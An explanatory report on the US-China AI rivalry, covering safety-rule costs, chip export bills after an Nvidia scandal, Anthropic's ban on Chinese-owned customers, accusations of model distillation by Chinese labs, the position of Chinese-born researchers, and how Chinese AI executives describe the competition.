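He argues against the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This shows that leads can disappear quickly, but a percentage gap in test scores doesn't measure how many months behind a country is. Someone who believes in the dominance doctrine could draw the opposite conclusion, that there is no time to spare because the lead is so fragile. The fast spread of AI is also a problem for Amodei, because he needs the lead to last long enough to use some of it for safety work.

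Abiri's argument about innovation relies heavily on research into environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also says that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. This evidence suggests that not every rule is a serious handicap, but installing a filter in a factory is not much like waiting for permission to train a model, so the effect on innovation depends on the rule.

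He is most convincing on security. Keeping American models a year ahead of China's wouldn't protect Americans if one of those models helped a small group design a biological weapon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing models for dangerous abilities protect against such threats. A government that gave up these safeguards would need to show that the extra speed makes up for losing them, but advocates of deregulation rarely try to show this.

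The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the United States is in an AI race with China and tries to measure how far safety rules would set the United States back. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which he equates to a lead of one or two years. He then considers the main safety laws under discussion when he wrote: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal equivalent. They require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find.

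He bases his estimate of the cost of testing on two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, which he estimates spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. If training a future flagship model costs at least $25 billion, testing adds about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of likely demands, such as outside audits. With these added costs, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

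Chip exports matter far more in Alexander's comparison. He cites a projection from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing Nvidia to sell China the advanced chips under discussion would reduce that to about twice as much. Alexander therefore finds it strange that people such as Sacks oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips. They could answer, as Huang argues, that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but they would then have to explain why deliberately giving up most of the compute advantage is safer than accidentally losing 2% of it.

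The 1–2% figure is a rough estimate for modest laws only. Alexander says that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that China would then be a relevant objection. Some proposals have since become much stronger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successors. Developers could do other work in the meantime, so they would not lose a full 60 to 90 days of progress. If they did, the delay would take up about 8% to 25% of a lead of one to two years, well above 1–2%, and more if the wait applied to several models in a row. Such a delay might still be worthwhile.

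Alexander also concedes that some rules could discourage ordinary users from adopting AI, such as Colorado's 2024 law requiring schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Slower adoption could hurt America's position because China hopes to make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. This makes the deregulatory argument stronger against rules for users than against safety tests for a few large developers. Some safety rules could even help America. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection also keeps out Chinese spies.

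### The Nvidia affair and the chip bills

In late 2026, a scandal advanced the case for export controls more than years of argument had. On October 29, the New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang, a woman close to Jensen Huang, was an asset of Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center firm that bought heavily from Nvidia and had already been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vance pressed the directors.

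Huang said he did not believe Alice Huang was an intelligence asset or that he had shared sensitive information, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. China's foreign ministry called the espionage claims unfounded. But The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reported that on December 1, after nearly 12 hours of closed questioning, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

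The diverted chips, unlike the affair, are relevant to whether selling chips to China is good policy, because they suggest that existing rules were poorly enforced. The licensing records that Mast released on November 19 are also relevant. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent, though none had shipped by then. Critics of the administration could now object to the approvals as well as the smuggling.

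Lawmakers from both parties used the scandal to push three bills into the defense package:

| Bill | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell and restrict their remote use; give Congress more oversight of exports | It takes decisions away from the president |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Chip companies called the technology untested and possibly infeasible |
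| Match Act | Press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, and impose them if talks fail | It would cost foreign firms such as ASML sales, and could antagonize allies |

Lau and colleagues described the ban on chip sales in a revised draft of the first bill as permanent, but Eastland reported slightly later, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that it would last at least 18 months. She also reported that negotiators had softened the Match Act to require equipment makers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than banning the work outright.

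Each bill has sponsors from both parties. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed Banks and Warren as sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act, and Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as sponsors of the Chip Security Act. Republican leaders who had stayed quiet when Trump allowed H200 sales a year earlier now said new limits were likely. The White House had helped draft provisions on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bills.

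The former congressman in Townhall made the best case against them. He had voted in 1998 to control commercial satellites as strictly as weapons, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He feared that chip buyers would also turn away from American suppliers, and noted that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier.

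The satellite precedent is a fair warning that customers in other countries might avoid American chips if the rules made them troublesome. It is less relevant to China, which was already restricting purchases of the H200 and would probably have supported Huawei anyway. The Match Act is partly meant to address this problem by bringing allied suppliers under the same limits, but it is uncertain whether allies would cooperate.

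By December 4, Eastland reported, Tim Scott had agreed to include all three measures in the defense package. Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have little choice but to sign because he wanted the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump had said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so his quarrel with Congress was partly about who should decide.

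The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the three bills. On this question, they agreed with Warren and Mast and disagreed with Nvidia, the most important chip supplier they share. Neither company sells chips to China, so they have much less to lose from supporting the bills than Huang does.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027, which gave Republicans a reason to settle the chip rules before then. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters could have been thinking about safety, jobs or electricity bills, so the result doesn't amount to a mandate on China. It also doesn't show whether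 Republicans and Democrats would give up some safety to stay ahead of China, which a test of the argument's popular appeal would have to measure.

The parties agree much less on rules for American AI companies. A new House caucus on AI safety does have co-chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members, who want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. But Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative National Review.

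Some on the left thought Amodei had asked for too little. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The China argument therefore separates him from Casar, who also wants binding safety laws, and aligns him with Republicans who may oppose those laws.

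How far federal law should override state AI laws is still unsettled. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act along similar lines in November, so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. Her draft would also require companies to disclose and audit AI that helps build its successors. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the original bill with her, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

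## Why did labs bar Chinese-controlled customers, and how has this affected Chinese-born researchers?

American AI companies have decided for themselves which Chinese customers to serve, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic has the strictest rule. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to its commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported, but a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to such subsidiaries.

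The rule bars any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever the organization operates. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the rule could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

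Suppose a Beijing company owns 70% of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 80% of a Singapore software firm. The Beijing company indirectly owns 56% of the firm (70% of 80%), so the firm can't use Claude, even if most of its staff and customers are Singaporean. If the holding company owned only 60% of the firm, the Beijing company's indirect stake would fall to 42%. The firm would probably still be barred, because the Beijing company would control the holding company, which would control the firm, and owning more than 50% is only one example of control. If the Beijing company instead held 30% directly and Singaporean investors held the rest, the firm could use Claude unless special voting rights gave the Beijing company control.

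The 50% test counts only shares that companies hold, so a Chinese citizen living in Singapore could own a firm there outright without the firm failing the test. The rule also doesn't mention the nationality of a customer's employees.

Anthropic's main reason is that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff object. A subsidiary with access to Claude might therefore build tools that end up with the Chinese military. It might also distill Claude to improve Chinese models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, which is as much a commercial worry as a security one. The legal argument is sound, but it matters far more for a cloud provider or a drone maker than for a Chinese-owned hotel chain, and the rule bars them all. One argument for such a broad rule is that Anthropic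 can check who owns a customer much more easily than how the customer will use Claude.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue and cited this as an example of acting against its short-term interest. Both figures come from the company, and neither has a stated period. Anthropic's sales were running at about $5 billion a year when it made the change, so an annual loss of this size would have been noticeable but small relative to sales.

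OpenAI had already limited sales to China a year earlier, although Semafor called this the first time an American AI company had done so. OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, but Chinese developers had been reaching its models through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block this traffic from July 9. Chinese AI companies immediately offered these developers discounts, so the block helped OpenAI's Chinese competitors find customers. Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service, in data centers outside China. Google leaves mainland China off the list of places where developers can use Gemini.

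OpenAI and Google restrict access mainly by the customer's location, while Anthropic also considers who owns the customer. The Singapore firm in the example could have satisfied a location rule. Neither kind of rule works for models whose weights are openly available.

### The distillation accusations

Anthropic says its ban did not keep Chinese labs from using Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in a February 12 letter to the House committee on China, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. According to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, OpenAI had said when R1 was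 released that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have distilled its models.

The US government then took up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies said the practice went back to at least 2024. At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

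Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. It accused Alibaba in a June letter to lawmakers, which Lawfare described. That September, it extended its accusations to seven Chinese labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the September counts for five of those labs.

| Published in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counts them | Period |
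|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before February 23 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Before February 23 |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before February 23 |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million, from over 25,000 accounts | April 22 to June 5 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
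| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's count for July works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's daily average, although Moonshot's total is larger.

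The two Alibaba counts are hard to reconcile unless Alibaba greatly increased its use of Claude around the time Anthropic complained to Congress, or Anthropic later attributed more traffic to Alibaba. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count took place in May or later, the other 122 million or so would have had to come in the 56 days after June 5, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That average is possible, since Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

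The counts also don't show how much any Chinese model gained. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled R1 into smaller models, so the 150,000 exchanges in the February accusation could have improved particular skills but could hardly explain a frontier model. Anthropic says that in some of those exchanges DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. If so, an American model was helping to build Chinese censorship, which fits Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian AI better than any count of exchanges does.

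### How solid are the accusations?

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from technical records of the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check this without the records. The joint advisory makes the general accusation more credible because three agencies signed it, but they probably relied heavily on data from the American companies, so it is weaker confirmation than a separate investigation would be. EconoTimes adds that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

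The dispute over Kimi K3 shows the difference between using Claude and copying it. When US officials accused Moonshot in July of building K3 on American technology, researchers said there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic published its count of 23 million exchanges two months later. If the count is accurate, Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers in the weeks before K3's launch, which gives the officials' accusation some support. But a lab can collect another model's answers and still have invented much of what makes its own model good.

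The accused companies have said very little. Liu noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder.

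China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Straits Times added that in July Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models' output.

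The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Fortune (2026) also asked where illicit distillation ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic answers that a campaign is illicit if it is covert, unauthorized and on an industrial scale. Using false accounts and stolen payment details would be wrong whatever the customer did with the answers. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss, because American labs trained their models on other people's work without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That doesn't excuse fraud by a Chinese lab, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to say it is defending the principle of consent.

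These accusations also bear on whether the customer ban works. A ban like this mainly stops companies that obey it, such as a Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore, while the labs Anthropic most wants to exclude have the strongest reason to get around it. It still helps, because it forces those labs to work covertly and gives Anthropic grounds to close their accounts. Technical defenses may do more. In October Anthropic reported early results showing that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. That is the company's own measurement, but if it holds up, Anthropic might not need such a broad ownership rule.

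### A resignation and what it shows about talent

Anthropic's rule applies to companies, but its announcement also described China as one of several "adversarial nations", and some of Anthropic's researchers come from China. One of them, the physicist Yao Shunyu, resigned fifteen days after the announcement. He had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 and 4.5, according to Tech Buzz China (2026). The article distinguishes him from another prominent AI researcher of the same name, who is now at Tencent.

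Yao explained why he left Anthropic in a blog post, *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025). About 40% of his reason was strong disagreement with the company's "anti-china statements", especially the phrase about adversarial nations. He said the other 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he couldn't disclose. He thought most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the phrase, and he still recommended the company to physicists who wanted to start in AI. He joined Google DeepMind on September 29.

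Yao moved from one American-owned lab to another, though his departure is sometimes described as America losing talent to China. Google keeps Gemini out of mainland China, and its executives had also written that democracies should lead in AI, though they didn't name China as the opponent. Yao objected to Anthropic's statements and didn't criticize the ownership rule in his post. Anthropic could have adopted the same rule while writing specifically about the Chinese government or Chinese law, with no obvious loss of security. It is impossible to know whether this would have kept him, because he didn't disclose the other 60% of his reasons for leaving.

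How much a lab risks by alienating Chinese researchers depends on how many there are. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied a sample of authors with papers accepted at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to birthplace, and on balance it probably undercounts Chinese-born researchers, since some went to college outside China.

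Most Chinese-born researchers in America have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracked 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American universities or companies in 2019, and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025. That is a high figure for a period that included a trade war, a pandemic and a federal campaign against Chinese espionage that frightened many scientists. But people who already had good jobs and families in America in 2019 are the least likely to leave, and the figure doesn't show whether students now in China will apply to American universities.

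That student has better options at home than students had a decade ago. EconoTimes reported that 41% of authors in Carnegie's NeurIPS 2025 sample worked in China and 34% in the United States. These figures are based on where people work rather than where they come from, so they can't be compared directly with MacroPolo's 38%.

All three samples come from conference papers, which are a worse guide to frontier labs than they used to be. Yao remarked that people doing core research no longer publish papers. The labs don't publish their researchers' national origins either, but the New York Times reported that seven of the first 11 hires Zuckerberg introduced for Meta's superintelligence lab in mid-2025 came from China. Eleven star recruits are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a lab that no longer appealed to Chinese-born researchers would lose much of the best talent.

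Company language is only one of the things that might drive Chinese-born researchers away, and probably not the main one. Visa rules can keep researchers out whatever they think of Anthropic's blog posts. On the day Yao resigned, President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in America.

### Spies and suspicion

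The labs have reason to worry about theft by employees. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese citizen, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account, while negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. Economic espionage is the more serious crime because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent program, in which he said he wanted to help China match international computing infrastructure. His lawyer argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of Google employees could see them.

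The jury rejected that defense, though it identifies a weakness in Google's security. Ding began copying files in 2022, and Google did not discover it until December 2023. Google would probably have caught him much sooner with an alarm that went off when any employee moved that much confidential material. Such an alarm would work equally well wherever the employee was born.

Amodei said in March 2025 that Chinese spies were almost certainly targeting companies like his, and that some AI secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. If he is right, an employee could memorize such a secret without downloading anything, which is the best argument for vetting people as well as protecting files. The Financial Times had reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more strictly because of Chinese espionage.

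Companies can examine a candidate's undisclosed employers, foreign funding and financial ties without treating birthplace as evidence. US law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but they exempt permanent residents. A Chinese-born researcher with a green card therefore has the same access under those rules as a US-born colleague.

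People inside a lab can find it difficult to keep distinguishing between a government and the people who come from its country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said its human resources staff had told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Employees such as Ding show that the intelligence threat is real, and a company would be wrong to forbid discussion of it. But colleagues who hear about the threat constantly may start to suspect anyone with a Chinese name.

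American universities have already seen the effects of this. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to China. Prosecutors dropped several of these cases, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. An Asian American scholars' group ran the survey, and scientists who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Even half that share would be a serious harm from a program meant to protect American research.

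Suspicion by origin is also a poor way to find spies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, the same share as in MacroPolo's sample, and five of those 380 are passing secrets to Beijing. Treating all 380 as suspects would wrongly implicate 375 people, and investigators would still have to identify the five. They would also overlook spies from elsewhere, such as Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer from Virginia whom a jury convicted in 2018 of spying for China. Restricting access to the most valuable code, and monitoring how everyone uses that access, would cover all 1,000 researchers and give the 375 innocent Chinese researchers much less reason to leave.

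## How do the heads of Chinese AI companies speak of the rivalry?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not think he needs talent from America. In July 2024 he told Waves, a Chinese business publication, that nobody on the team behind his V2 model had come back from overseas. He said the world's top 50 experts might not be in China, but perhaps his company could train such people itself. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the full interview. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* counted only two media interviews with Liang by early 2025, both in Waves.

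In May 2023, Liang Wenfeng explained why his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was moving into AI. He said the work had no direct connection to finance, so he had created DeepSeek as a separate company, according to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). DeepSeek's mission statement refers only to curiosity about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and ChinaTalk notes that it mentions neither competition nor safety.

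### Contributing rather than following

Liang's main theme in 2024 was that China should contribute original work. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was one of originality versus imitation, rather than the year or two people often cited. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had made money from applications and waited for better hardware and software from elsewhere. He credited that progress to generations of "Western-led tech communities".

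He also said that the ban on shipping advanced chips to China was a problem for his company, but that "money has never been the problem for us." He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, or four times as much in total for the same result. Supporters of export controls can fairly cite his remarks as evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs.

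Other Chinese executives said the opposite. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the same month, Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, said people should drop the idea that China cannot lead in AI without advanced chips, as Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud* reported. Huawei stands to gain if Chinese labs believe him, because it makes the chips they use when they can't get Nvidia's.

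Liang said DeepSeek published its models because sharing work earns respect and because secrecy protects a company only temporarily, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He called open source more a cultural practice than a commercial one, a position that was easier to take while a hedge fund was funding DeepSeek.

This is national pride, and it overlaps with techno-nationalism because Liang ties China's standing to what its engineers invent. But he did not say that China's form of government should prevail or that America had to lose. A Japanese engineer in the 1970s could have made the same speech about Japan. Altman and Amodei argue that democracies should hold the technology, which would make no sense coming from an undemocratic country.

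### A 20% chance of leading

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. A panel moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question and said he wasn't supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. Pressed for a number, he said 20%, which he called already very optimistic.

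ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) uses that wording. Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also has "less than 20 percent". In either version, he thought 20% was generous.

Lin was the only panelist who gave a number, though reports often treat his estimate as the view of China's AI industry as a whole. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who shares a name with the physicist who left Anthropic, called the probability "quite high". He reasoned that Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible, and often improve on it. They would still need better chipmaking machines, more business customers and more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas.

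Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said in a talk that the gap with the United States might still be widening, because the best American models are closed and China's success with open ones had made people there feel better than they should. Zhipu's shares had begun trading in Hong Kong two days earlier, and such a pessimistic remark was unlikely to help the stock.

Lin based his pessimism on compute. He thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much as China, and the low end of that range is close to the estimates from Anthropic and Alexander. He said OpenAI and others spend much of their compute on research for the next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute just to meet existing commitments.

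Pessimism can also help raise money. The moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. Altman had similarly called America's lead "far from guaranteed" before asking for data centers. Lin's estimate is still fairly credible because he was plainly reluctant to give it.

### Superintelligence, sanctions and superheroes

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has described ambitions closest to those of the American labs. In September 2025 he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. He said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already committed to AI and cloud computing over three years. Amadori and colleagues also count Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming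 for superintelligence.

Wu was speaking to developers and customers who might rent Alibaba's computers, and he presented superintelligence as a stage of technology rather than a prize for one country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That may be true of the government, but at least one of the country's largest companies says it wants to reach superintelligence.

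Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said on a podcast with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund in April 2024 that China was perhaps two years behind the leading American companies, partly because of chip restrictions. A few months earlier, Alibaba had canceled plans to list its cloud business separately, citing the same restrictions. Baidu's Robin Li was more worried about competition at home. In November 2023 he complained that China already had 238 large models and called the duplication a waste of resources.

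American sanctions have hurt Huawei more than any of these companies, yet its founder, Ren Zhengfei, speaks warmly of the United States. "I am pro-American," he said in remarks that ChinaTalk translated. He recalled building Huawei on the world's best components, many of them American, and being dumbfounded when sanctions cut off the supply. In June 2025 he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's best chip was a generation behind America's but that combining many chips could make up for the gap. That November, according to Caixin (2025), he told contestants in an international programming competition to expect a surplus of computing power rather than a shortage.

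Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute* reports that Ren also said Huawei could simply buy quantum computers once they matured, which suggests he still expects suppliers to be willing to sell to Huawei.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has come closer to describing AI as a race. After DeepSeek released R1, he described the company as part of a Chinese team of "Avengers" that would counter American dominance in AI. Even he described a contest between two countries' industries and did not claim that one political system had to defeat the other.

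### What Liang told his investors

In 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. Sinocism (2026) puts the total at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. In July an alleged transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors spread across the Chinese internet.

Fan and Li (2026) say in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the account of Liang's comments. But people familiar with the matter told them that Liang suspended a second fundraising round partly because he was frustrated by reports of the comments, which suggests that he had made at least some of the comments.

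The transcript may show what a Chinese founder says when he isn't addressing the public. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang expected America to keep its lead in capability for now, while China would supply the world with cheap AI, as it had with cheap manufactured goods. He used the phrase "historic mission" when discussing breaking America's hold over hardware. He said DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic industry, and that its competitors needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

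These remarks are more nationalistic than those in his 2024 interview, and if the last one is genuine, it supports Amodei's complaint that Chinese labs get around the controls. But Liang still made no claim about political systems. The investors he was addressing included a state AI fund, so his audience was partly political.

In Momentum Asia's translation, Liang also said the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help build the one after it, which is the step that worries Amodei most. Liang called this the fastest route to AGI and thought progress might then speed up, though with no single critical point. According to the dominance doctrine, the leader will pull away through this same process.

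Liang expected three or four Chinese companies to survive, with fairly small differences between them in time and cost and no windfall profits for anyone. If that holds between countries too, a lead is worth much less than Amodei thinks. But Liang's company is behind, and ChinaTalk remarks that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

### Why they speak this way

The Chinese state expects its leading companies to serve national goals and gives their founders recognition in return. On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang joined academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies at a meeting where China's premier asked for views on government policy. Liang told his investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", but the state AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the round, about 2% of the total. His statement could still be true in the sense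 that the fund was buying shares rather than giving a subsidy. But having the fund as a shareholder gives him good reason to talk about supporting domestic chips.

State media also highlight foreigners' reliance on Chinese AI. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's cloud business published excerpts from a state television program. The program's host linked AI to the government's economic plans, then cited Airbnb's reliance on a Chinese model.

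Those foreign customers give Chinese companies a reason to avoid talk of rival blocs. According to Fortune (2026), Qwen has won over developers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East, and Meta trained Muse Spark partly on it. Lin told the Beijing conference that his team had added Korean after Korean developers complained, and that friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. He said that anyone who didn't want to help all of humanity would do better not to build AI. Yao of Tencent said that many Chinese teams look abroad because businesses there are more willing to pay. A Chinese company can't offer a foreign government membership of a democratic coalition, as Altman can, so it does better by presenting its model as cheap, open and politically neutral.

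Stock market listings encourage similar caution. A company has to disclose serious risks to investors in its prospectus, and Zhipu had an obvious one because the US government had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of helping China's military. A company in that position gains nothing by describing itself as a weapon against America. DeepSeek has also begun preparing to go public, according to Fan and Li.

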